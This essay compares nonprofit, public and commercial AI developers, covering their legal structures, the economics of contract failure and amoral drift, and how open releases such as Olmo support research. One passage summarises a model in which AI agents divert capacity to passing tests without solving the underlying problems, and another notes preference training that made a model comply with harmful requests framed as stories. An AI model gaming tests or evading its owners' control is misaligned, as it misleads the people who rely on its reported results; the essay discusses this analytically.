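# Nonprofit and for-profit AI developers: whether their goals differ, and whether society gains from having both

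## Which AI developers are nonprofit, which are commercial, and what is the argument about?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which get their money from customers and investors. A smaller group of nonprofit institutes and university projects uses grants, donations and public funds to train AI models for stated scientific or humanitarian purposes. Supporters of the nonprofits argue that they pursue different goals from commercial developers, and that having several kinds of developer benefits society and makes the industry behave better.

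Either claim can be true without the other. Nonprofits might have quite different goals but be too small to matter, or they might only add another competitor to a dangerous race. And even if every developer had the same goals, several could still be better than one, because researchers at one laboratory can catch what others missed.

The line between nonprofit and commercial developers is also not always clear. OpenAI is a company controlled by a nonprofit, and Anthropic is a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The effect of these arrangements depends on who appoints the directors, who may receive the profits, and who can sue if the organisation ignores its purpose.

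### The legal forms

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, receive the profits and can sue directors who neglect their interests. A wider mission has no such protection. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus when it went public in 2004, but the motto had no legal force, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would, in Gadinis's view, have breached their duty to shareholders, because he offered so much more than their advisers estimated the company was worth.

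A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, which economists call the nondistribution constraint. It can still pay salaries. It has no shareholders to vote out its directors, who usually choose their own successors. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose, and private donors have a harder time doing so. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million while it was a pure nonprofit, sued, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust. Fortune (2026) reported that the court dismissed his claims as filed too late in May 2026, after an advisory jury verdict. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, and Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that he would appeal.

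A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders still elect the directors and take the profits. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs both OpenAI's company and Anthropic, the directors must also balance the shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a specific public benefit named in its charter. This duty is hard to enforce because directors don't owe it to any member of the public. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

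Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At $1.5 trillion, the expected valuation of Anthropic in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2% of the shares would be worth $30 billion. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 lowered the threshold to $2 million, which allowed many more shareholders to sue, though their claims face the same lenient test. Shareholders are also an odd choice to protect a public benefit, since a decision in the public's favour would cost them money.

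Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, and Delaware does not, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. But a company can also give up benefit corporation status. Musk's AI company, xAI, became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024 by amending its charter. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

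Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Delaware law does not require. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and vote a special share. According to Ortutay, the trustees elect three of the seven directors outright. The other shareholders, among whom the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Anthropic's filing counts that seat towards a majority for the trust, so the majority depends on that appointment.

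OpenAI is the main example of a nonprofit that controls a company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. Profits go largely to other shareholders. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Shareholders can sue under the Delaware rules, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the charity. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before allowing it, including a requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

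A publicly funded project has no owners. The clearest example in AI development is Apertus, a language model that Switzerland's two federal technology institutes (ETH Zurich and EPFL) built with the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss government appoints the board that oversees both institutes. Nobody can collect dividends from Apertus or bring a shareholder lawsuit over it. A citizen who thinks the project is going in the wrong direction has to persuade parliament, which approves its funding.

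### The developers in late 2026

It is hard to tell the developers apart by their mission statements. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared the statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all three promise, in nearly the same words, to benefit humanity, although Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company and the other two have unusual structures. The nonprofits' statements differ mainly in being narrower, naming open science or safety as what they aim to deliver.

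| Developer | Legal form | Main source of money | Stated purpose | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company, Alphabet | Alphabet's revenue, mostly from advertising | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Gemini models, closed |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control | Customers and investors | Ensure that human-level general AI benefits everyone | GPT models and ChatGPT, mostly closed |
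| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects directors | Customers and investors | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Claude models, closed |
| Ai2 | Nonprofit | Paul Allen's fortune; US government and Nvidia | Use AI to solve the world's biggest problems, in the open | Olmo language models, fully open |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit | Grants and donations, some from companies | Open research on language models | Pythia models, datasets and testing software, fully open |
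| LawZero | Nonprofit | Philanthropy; Canadian and German governments | AI that is safe by design | Research towards a "Scientist AI" |
| Apertus | Project of Swiss public institutions | Swiss public funds | A transparent, multilingual model for public use | Two language models, fully open |

Some nonprofit developers get some of their support from companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, began in 2014 with the backing of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and GeekWire reports that an Allen entity, the Fund for Science and Technology, remains a major funder. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia are also providing $152 million in funding and infrastructure over five years for open models that scientists can use in their research. The NSF says the first applications include searching for new materials and predicting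 what proteins do. Ai2 announced in November 2026 that Google's charitable arm is helping to pay for a new generation of its climate models. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and became a formal nonprofit in 2023, has also taken money from AI companies.

LawZero started out closer to a conventional charity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reported that part of the money was for a Berlin office and for computing power in Canada. LawZero is legally a nonprofit, but its funding is now mostly public. The government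 funding is about what Anthropic takes in over two days, based on the $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 that Lévesque cites from the company's filing.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open releases

Developers also differ in how much of a model they release. Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Outside researchers can send the model questions but cannot examine its weights.

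An open-weight release lets anyone download a model's weights, run the model on their own machines and retrain it for other purposes, including to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the files after release. Users still may not know what text the model was trained on, since many developers publish the weights but not the training data.

Besides the weights, a fully open release includes the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training. Researchers can use the saved versions to find when a model learned a skill or memorised a passage, which they cannot do with the final weights alone. EleutherAI published 154 such versions of each of its Pythia models. With the training data, researchers can also check whether a model that answers a test question correctly was trained on the answer.

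Openness is not a reliable sign that a developer is a nonprofit, although the fully open models in the table all come from nonprofits and public institutions. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are for-profit and publish the weights of many of their models. OpenAI was still wholly a nonprofit in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full version nine months later.

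### How the argument began

The present argument goes back to the founding of OpenAI. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the most prominent laboratory working towards general AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build general AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in litigation between the two men.

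The public announcement that December did not mention Google. It introduced OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI planned to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Its backers included Musk, Altman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Amazon Web Services and Infosys. They committed $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Bengio, who started his own nonprofit a decade later, was listed as an adviser.

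One sentence of the announcement exists in two versions. The version on OpenAI's site today calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the day of the announcement, ends the sentence with "as is possible safely". Safety and wide distribution can conflict, and a nonprofit has to choose between them just as a company does, even though it has no shareholders.

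Hoffman later made the fullest early case for having a nonprofit in the field. His essay *OpenAI and AI Futures*, from about 2018, praised the researchers in the corporate laboratories, some of them his close friends, but argued that "counterbalancing institutions" were still essential because a corporation's structure directs it towards revenue, profit and competitive position, however decent its staff. He argued that the public would gain from a nonprofit because it could make tools for every company and country, act as a neutral host when the industry had to discuss standards or safety, and spend on safety without worrying about the return. It could also be a role model for the rest of the industry. It did not have to give its technology away, and Hoffman wrote that OpenAI was "not about open source development".

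This combines the two claims. The benefits that Hoffman lists need an organisation that is independent of the companies and has computing power on their scale, which nonprofit status alone does not guarantee. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help pay for computing on that scale, and Microsoft became a large investor.

Doubts about the nonprofit form date from OpenAI's founding. Eleven days after the announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and Nonprofits* (Siegel, 2015) relayed a comment from the Digital Civil Society Lab at Stanford University. The commenter welcomed the founders' aims but saw "no reason to assume that the nonprofit structure is sufficient" to achieve them, wanted people to rethink the nonprofit corporation, and was unsure that it suited holding digital resources for long-term public benefit. Lévesque has since gone further, concluding that Google, OpenAI and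 Anthropic, despite their different structures, all put money first when it conflicts with their mission. This is a serious criticism of hybrid structures, but all three of her cases raise capital from people who expect a return, so we can infer less from it about an organisation like Ai2, which has no investors to satisfy.

### Number, ownership and variety

People who call for more diversity among AI developers can mean different things. They may want more separate developers, so that no single one dominates. They may want more types of owner, with charities and public bodies working alongside companies. Or they may want models that differ more in how they work, their training data and how they fail.

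The number of developers, the range of owners and the variety of systems do not always grow together. If five new companies start selling chatbots, there are more developers but the range of owners stays the same. Ai2's Olmo widens the range of owners, but it is a language model of broadly the same design as its commercial rivals. LawZero is attempting a different kind of system. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a mathematical safety case for "Scientist AI", which is meant to make predictions without pursuing aims of its own and could serve as a check on companies' models. A commercial laboratory could in principle build the same thing, which would increase the variety of systems without widening the range of owners.

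The hoped-for benefits also differ. Lower prices and a choice of supplier depend mostly on the number of developers. The usual reason to want other types of owner is to get work done that no customer will pay for. Protection against a shared fault depends on how much the systems themselves differ. If ten laboratories train similar models on the same web pages, the same error can appear in all ten models, whoever owns them.

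## Why would a developer's legal form change what it pursues?

Legal form affects a developer mainly by changing what the people in charge stand to gain. In 1980 the law professor Henry Hansmann used this idea to explain why nonprofits sell so many goods and services, although they have no shareholders pressing them to be efficient. Buyers often cannot tell whether they are getting what they paid for, so a company can cut corners and keep the savings. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. A nonprofit's managers can cut corners too, but the nondistribution constraint stops them from paying themselves the profit, so buyers have more reason to trust them. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* describes contract failure as the leading economic theory of why nonprofit enterprise exists. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) uses colleges as its example and applies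 Hansmann's question to OpenAI.

### What AI users cannot judge

Users can check a good deal about an AI model themselves. A programmer can run the code it writes, and anyone can compare prices and speed. It is much harder to find out whether the developer cut safety tests short to meet a launch date, what it does with private conversations, or whether the model's recommendations favour companies that pay for it. Users also often ask about subjects they don't know, where they struggle to spot wrong answers.

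A contract can deal with some of this. A business customer can forbid a developer to train on its data and sue if it does. But a promise to "test carefully" is hard to define, and a court would struggle to decide whether the developer had kept it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* that in many industries the difficulty of enforcing such promises is a bigger problem than customers' ignorance. One of their examples is a nursing home that sedates its patients because sedatives are a cheap way to keep them calm. A family may suspect this and still be unable to write a contract that prevents it.

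Nonprofit status is only one way to protect buyers who can't judge quality themselves. Glaeser and Shleifer report that the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why diamond sellers are not nonprofits. Few buyers can judge a diamond, but the Gemological Institute of America, itself a nonprofit, can grade it for them. By the same logic, AI companies could stay commercial if buyers had a trustworthy outsider to test the models. LawZero, for example, plans to build a system that could check companies' models. A fully open release also helps, because independent researchers can examine the training data instead of taking the developer's word. Nonprofits tend to release their models this way, so users need the nonprofit guarantee least for those models.

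Customers can also leave. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that there are nonprofit hospitals but not nonprofit doctors because a patient can easily get a second opinion from another doctor. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask a rival chatbot the same question in seconds, although the rival may have the same fault.

Donors are in a weaker position than customers because they cannot take their money back and usually don't receive what they pay for. Replying to an early critic, Hansmann repeated his original article's point that contract failure is a much weaker force among nonprofits funded by sales than among those funded by donations. Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that the theory makes sense only for donors. If so, it explains LawZero and Ai2, which depend on gifts and grants, much better than it would explain a nonprofit selling chatbot subscriptions.

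A more recent critique, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to the usual comparison between what a nonprofit's manager and a company's manager would each gain by cheating. The objection has some force, because a manager who gains half as much as a rival from skipping a safety test may still gain enough to skip it.

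### A founder who cares about quality

Glaeser and Shleifer turned the theory into a small model with one founder and one product. The founder picks a legal form, sells the product for what buyers will pay given the quality they expect, and then decides how good to make it. Because no court can check the quality, only a personal penalty, such as a guilty conscience or a damaged reputation, stops the founder from delivering a poor product. The founder bears a penalty of b for each unit by which quality falls short.

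Producing quality q costs c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. Because the buyer has already paid, every dollar a for-profit founder spends on quality reduces their income by a dollar. This founder improves the product until the cost of one more unit of quality, c′(q), equals b.

A nonprofit founder cannot take the surplus as income and can spend it only on perquisites such as better offices or longer holidays. A dollar of these is worth d to the founder, where d is less than 1, so spending a dollar on quality means giving up only d. The rule becomes d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d.

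Suppose quality q costs q²/2, so that one more unit costs q. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, the for-profit founder chooses a quality of 1 and the nonprofit founder chooses 2. If b is 0, both choose 0 because neither minds delivering a bad product, so the nonprofit form can only strengthen a motive the founder already has.

The size of the effect depends on d, which may be close to 1 in an AI laboratory because a founder who most wants to train a bigger model can spend a nonprofit's surplus on that. If the founder values a dollar of extra compute at 90 cents (d = 0.9), nonprofit status raises quality only from 1 to about 1.11.

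Even a selfish founder might accept the constraint, because buyers expect higher quality under it and pay more. Suppose buyers will pay a price z for a product of quality 2, and 2 less for each unit of quality below that. The table keeps b = 1 and d = 0.5 and compares a modest market, where z is 4, with a lucrative one, where z is 10.

| | For-profit, z = 4 | Nonprofit, z = 4 | For-profit, z = 10 | Nonprofit, z = 10 |
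|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Price | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Production cost | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Surplus | 1.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 8 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | 1.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Personal cost of falling short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Founder's total | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 4 |

The founder does better with a nonprofit in the modest market but with a for-profit company in the lucrative one, and the switch comes at z = 5. The founder's conscience is the same in both markets, but choosing a nonprofit means giving up more money in the lucrative one. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. An AI developer that starts as a research project and ends up with billions in revenue moves from the modest market on the left of the table to the lucrative one on the right.

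A nonprofit's founder may later want to change its legal form, so the promise to buyers is worth something only if the founder cannot collect the money first, convert the nonprofit into a company and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the promise fairly credible because it restricts what a converted nonprofit can do with its profits, though they acknowledged some abuses.

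The model also complicates comparisons between real developers. Under a technical condition on costs, the founders who care most about quality choose nonprofit status. If nonprofit laboratories turn out to behave better, part of the reason may be their founders, who might also have behaved well running a company.

Donations, like the nonprofit form, weaken the incentive to skimp on quality. Each additional perquisite is worth less to a founder than the last, so a founder who has received a generous gift gains less from skimping. A gift to a for-profit company just makes its owner richer. But in the model, donors give a dollar less for each dollar the nonprofit gets elsewhere, because they expect their gifts to make less difference. American studies that Glaeser and Shleifer cite also find that government funding displaces private giving, though not completely. LawZero's large government grants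 could reduce its private donations in this way.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Contract failure is about protecting the buyer or the donor. It doesn't cover a model that helps its user break into someone else's computer, since the user got what they paid for. That harm is an externality, because it falls on an outsider and isn't included in the price.

Externalities can lead the firms in an industry to act in ways that leave them all worse off. In an economy of 100 equal companies, suppose one could earn $10 million by adding AI capacity that raises expected losses across the economy by $50 million. It would bear only $500,000 of those losses, so it would go ahead. If all 100 companies did the same, each would earn $10 million and bear $50 million in expected losses.

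Pinter (2026) models a version of this problem for AI in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In his model, many identical firms buy computing capacity and give it to AI agents. Each agent splits the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem that the test was meant to measure. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the test score. The firm's owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. A disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

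Markets partly discourage agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. When agents do divert it, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work becomes scarce, and cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of it more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. The risk of disaster weakens this incentive, because a disaster would wipe out much of the profit from useful work but leave the agent's test score unchanged.

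Owners decide how much capacity to buy before any of this happens. Each firm is tiny, so its owner treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed. Pinter proves that if agents divert some capacity, people are better off when all firms together buy slightly less of it. The proof requires that when one extra unit of diversion raises the risk, agents respond by diverting less than one further unit. In his numerical example, the firms choose a capacity of 1, while the best level for society is about 0.86. At a capacity of 1, the last unit costs 0.200 but is worth only 0.141 to society. Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the result, so they can't be used to estimate how much real developers should cut.

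The result also has limits. With two industries, Pinter finds a case in which one invests too little, because its growth makes the other industry's product scarcer and draws that industry's agents back to useful work. When he asked leading AI models for plausible values for the one-industry version, their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the common risk, at least for now. If owners could stop diversion altogether, there would be no gap between private and social interests. Checking the agents is costly, but Pinter finds that firms can do some good by jointly moving a little money from capacity to checking.

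In Pinter's model, firms overinvest even though the households that own them also suffer the disaster, because no single firm's restraint would noticeably lower the risk. Nonprofits would overinvest too if they all wanted to do as much science as possible and took the danger as given. A nonprofit has an advantage only if its managers take harm to outsiders into account. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument then applies, because the profit these managers give up by holding back is worth less to them than it would be in a for-profit firm. But one small developer that holds back does little good unless others do too.

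### The case for profit

Defenders of the profit motive point out that when a business pays for an AI model, it gives up money it could have spent on something else, which is decent evidence that the model is useful. A grant committee's approval is weaker evidence, because its members won't be using the model. Investors also have good reason to ask why a project is late or expensive chips are sitting idle, because they could lose their money.

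*Agents without principals*, an article in the New York Law School Law Review, argues that without shareholders demanding profits, a nonprofit can become inefficient or spend money on activities its patrons would refuse to fund if they could see them. This waste could exceed the dividends a company would have paid. The article also points out that the nondistribution constraint doesn't help donors choose between two nonprofits. For example, neither Ai2 nor EleutherAI pays dividends, so a donor can't use that to decide between them.

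A nonprofit cannot distribute profits to its owners, so its managers may spend the money on what they like. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model they spend it on comfortable offices, but managers of a research laboratory might use it to pursue prestige, a larger staff or admired papers, and neglect duller work that outsiders need. Glaeser and Shleifer also observe that many donors are really customers, who buy social standing or pay for a research post in a favourite subject. A laboratory that relies on one rich donor may therefore study whatever interests that donor.

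These are good reasons to doubt that nonprofits automatically serve the public. They are weaker as a defence of profit, because revenue measures only what paying customers want. It leaves out people who cannot pay and the victims of an externality. The economist Milton Friedman's answer, in 1970, was that executives should generally make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. Shareholders could then give to charity as they pleased, and the government could deal with the harm.

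Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this argument for corporate donations, since a shareholder can give to a charity as well as a company can. They reject it where the same act produces both the profit and the damage, and the damage is hard to undo. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. If shareholders want fewer such killings, refusing to sell the magazines may do more good than selling them and giving the profits to a gun control campaign. Open weights are a clear case in AI, because if a company publishes a model that turns out to help criminals, donations can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

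Hart and Zingales are also less confident than Friedman about leaving government to deal with the harm. Politics is often slow or inefficient, and some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into regulation.

### Amoral drift

A company whose founder cares about outsiders may not keep acting on that concern. Hart and Zingales imagine a founder who is about to sell her company to the public and can make it "clean" or "dirty". Suppose the dirty company would earn $100 million and do $50 million of damage to other people, while the clean one would earn $80 million and do none. Society gains $80 million from the clean company and $50 million from the dirty one. Choosing clean loses the founder $20 million and prevents $50 million of damage, so she does it if she values preventing a dollar of damage to others at more than 40 cents of her own money.

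Her choice may not last once she has sold her shares. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies it to AI companies. A bidder who plans to make the company dirty can offer $90 million for shares that are worth $80 million while it stays clean. A small shareholder might prefer a clean company and would vote for one if hers were the deciding vote. But she knows her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she feels no responsibility for it and takes the money. Most of the others do the same. Directors who want to keep control foresee this and make the company dirty before a bidder does. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price, so the drift can happen without any bidder.

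A founder can resist by writing the clean policy into the charter, keeping shares with extra votes, or handing control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. These all take power from shareholders, but the Harvard chapter argues that this is not enough in AI, where companies depend on a few skilled researchers and on the technology giants that supply their compute. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they also hold a claim on future profits. They can press for profit by threatening to leave or to withhold what the company needs, however little power ordinary shareholders have. The chapter treats Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, after the nonprofit board had fired him, as a sign of this pressure.

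The argument suggests that a pure nonprofit is more likely to keep to its mission than a company with one, because it has no shares for bidders to buy or employees to hold. It can still drift towards the wishes of a large donor, a government or a chip supplier. Without shares, it also lacks a powerful way to attract money and staff.

### Turning the laboratories into nonprofits

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose that the core AI laboratories could become not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and collective ownership. They belong to the "post-growth" school of economics, whose members want rich countries to pursue wellbeing and environmental sustainability instead of economic growth. They think competition for profit, data and market dominance has locked the companies into an arms race. They also fear that developing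 AI in an economy devoted to endless growth amounts to training the AI itself to pursue growth.

That last step needs more argument than they give it, because a company's aims are distinct from its model's aims. For example, a company desperate to grow can train a model to answer chemistry questions, and a charity can train one that games its tests.

The evidence for the conversion itself is limited. O'Neill and colleagues write that research suggests cooperatives and not-for-profit businesses are more likely than shareholder-owned companies to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems, citing two works. One of these, Jennifer Hinton's *Fit for purpose?* (2020), is a self-described conceptual article. It compares two imagined economies, one made up entirely of for-profit businesses and the other of not-for-profits, and argues that the contrast is plausible. It does not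 measure how comparable businesses of the two kinds behave.

Hinton's categories also fit the proposal badly. O'Neill and colleagues give worker cooperatives as an example of the democratic ownership they favour, but Hinton classes these as for-profit because they can share profits among their members. An AI laboratory owned by its workers would give its researchers the kind of claim on profits that the Harvard chapter raises concerns about. Hinton also notes that a not-for-profit business can borrow or accept gifts but cannot sell shares. A laboratory that converted could therefore no longer raise money from new shareholders, and someone would have to settle with existing shareholders.

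Glaeser and Shleifer's model gives some support to the proposal to force AI companies to become nonprofits. If the people running a company already care about safety, taking away their profits should make them act on that concern more. But founders who choose nonprofit status tend to be those who care most about such goals, and a forced conversion would also include companies whose managers care less. Managers who care only about being first would be just as eager to win after the conversion.

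Conversion might not calm the arms race. Developers can race for prestige, or because each thinks the others are dangerous, and OpenAI was a nonprofit when it entered the race with Google. In Pinter's model, the public already owns every firm, but the problem persists because it comes from separate decisions about a shared risk, so publicly owned laboratories could race much as companies do.

O'Neill and colleagues also suggest nationalising AI development, or moving it into an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This deals with the race more directly, because a single developer has no rival to fear and is responsible for all of the risk. That developer would still need managers who cared about the risk, and no independent laboratory of the same size would exist to notice their mistakes.

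## What do nonprofit and commercial developers do differently?

Nonprofit and commercial AI developers have mission statements that sound alike. Economic theory explains why nonprofits might behave differently, but not whether they do. In practice, the two differ most clearly in what they publish.

### What they release

In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the release also included the training data, the code that cleaned the data and trained the models, the training logs, the tests, and versions of the models saved at every stage. Ai2 published the exact mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the main stage of training and the pool of 9 trillion tokens it drew from, so that other people can make a different selection. In *Olmo 3 and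 the Open LLM Renaissance*, Wolfe judges that the models lag behind the best commercial ones but notes that anyone with the hardware could retrain them from scratch.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is the same size as the larger Olmo 3 model, and the two did about equally well in Ai2's tests. Anyone can download either model, but Alibaba has not released Qwen 3 32B's training data or even its base model, the version before it is trained to follow instructions and reason step by step.

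The missing parts matter most to people studying why a model behaves as it does. Late in training, developers often show a model pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. This stage made Olmo 3 more capable, but also more likely to help with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. According to Ai2 (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the "better" answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected answer discouraged it. Goodfire also found that Olmo had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to test for.

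With the weights alone, Goodfire could have discovered that the model complied too often, but not which training examples had caused this. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an earlier experiment on Olmo 2 in which the company removed the examples it had flagged and retrained the model. This significantly reduced the harmful behaviour.

Other researchers have used the data to study where a model's abilities come from. Two researchers at Georgia Tech examined which kinds of writing taught Olmo 3 to reason about people's feelings and intentions. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion training documents and estimated how much each influenced the model's answers on four tests. Literature, customer support threads and other writing about people had an unusually strong influence on the test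 of social reasoning. The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its score on that test fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category, which is better evidence of a cause than the estimates alone.

Researchers can also restart training from the saved versions. In a study Ai2 describes, researchers did this from early, middle and late points in Olmo's training, adding new facts about every 100 steps to see how the model absorbed them. They kept the rest of the data the same so they could attribute any change to the new facts.

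Hidden training data can also mislead researchers who are studying other things. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding a model for things unrelated to the right answer raised its test scores as much as rewarding right answers did. That can happen if the test questions were in the model's training data.

But having the training data does not guarantee that researchers can fix a behaviour. Rosser and Lee trained a cheap version of Olmo 3, identified behaviours that appeared during training, removed the examples that seemed most responsible and retrained it. Most of the behaviours barely changed. Refusals did change, which fits Goodfire's success with harmful requests. The result was still useful because it ruled out a simple explanation that researchers could not have tested on Qwen.

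Ai2 aimed its newest release, Olmicro, at researchers with little hardware. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes five small models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 versions saved during training. Training the smallest from scratch takes about a day on one machine with eight chips. Because all five follow the same recipe, researchers can check whether a result on a small model holds for a larger one. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

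Few well-known open releases share as much as Ai2's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. None included the data recipe the definition requires, meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. Some developers do publish one. In the report's introduction, Mozilla praises the Swiss team behind Apertus for releasing its weights, data and training code, and Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford University's Marin as fully open.

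Open weights, by contrast, are now an ordinary commercial product. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. A business that wants a cheap model to run on its own machines needs only the weights and has little use for 1,707 unfinished versions of the model.

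### Which problems they choose, and for whom

Ai2 also works on problems with few paying customers. Besides language models, its listed projects include climate modelling; EarthRanger, software that helps wildlife reserves track animals and patrols; and Skylight, which helps governments find illegal fishing. It contributes to health less directly, through independent researchers who have used its open releases to find gaps in models' medical knowledge. These projects show where Ai2 puts its effort, but not how much poaching or illegal fishing they have prevented.

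LawZero's Scientist AI is meant only to predict, whereas most leading developers are building agents. Agents pursue a goal by taking a series of actions, such as writing and running code until a program works. In Scientist AI's design, one part proposes explanations for the data, and another uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Someone could ask it how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

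A company could sell such a safeguard, but agents that finish a customer's work are a more obvious product. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 13 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that nine stated which technical standards their models support for working as agents. So the difference in research aims is real, but it is still mostly a difference in aims. LawZero's safety case is mathematical, and outsiders cannot test it as they could a trained model.

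Apertus and the Māori speech models are for people a company might overlook. The training text for Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, a Swiss national language with only tens of thousands of speakers. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language that Mozilla says "has no commercial market to speak of". Mozilla also describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to work without a signal.

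The Māori project also shows that developers outside the commercial market can put different goals ahead of revenue. Ai2 publishes everything it can so that anyone may reuse it. The broadcaster chose a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, because those communities might not want a distant company to build a product from their voices.

A model built for a public purpose can perform worse than a commercial one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 70-billion-weight version of Apertus scored 70.2 in Ai2's tests. Qwen 3, a commercial model with fewer than half as many weights, scored 88.8. Speakers of minority languages may still get better answers from a commercial model that was not designed for them.

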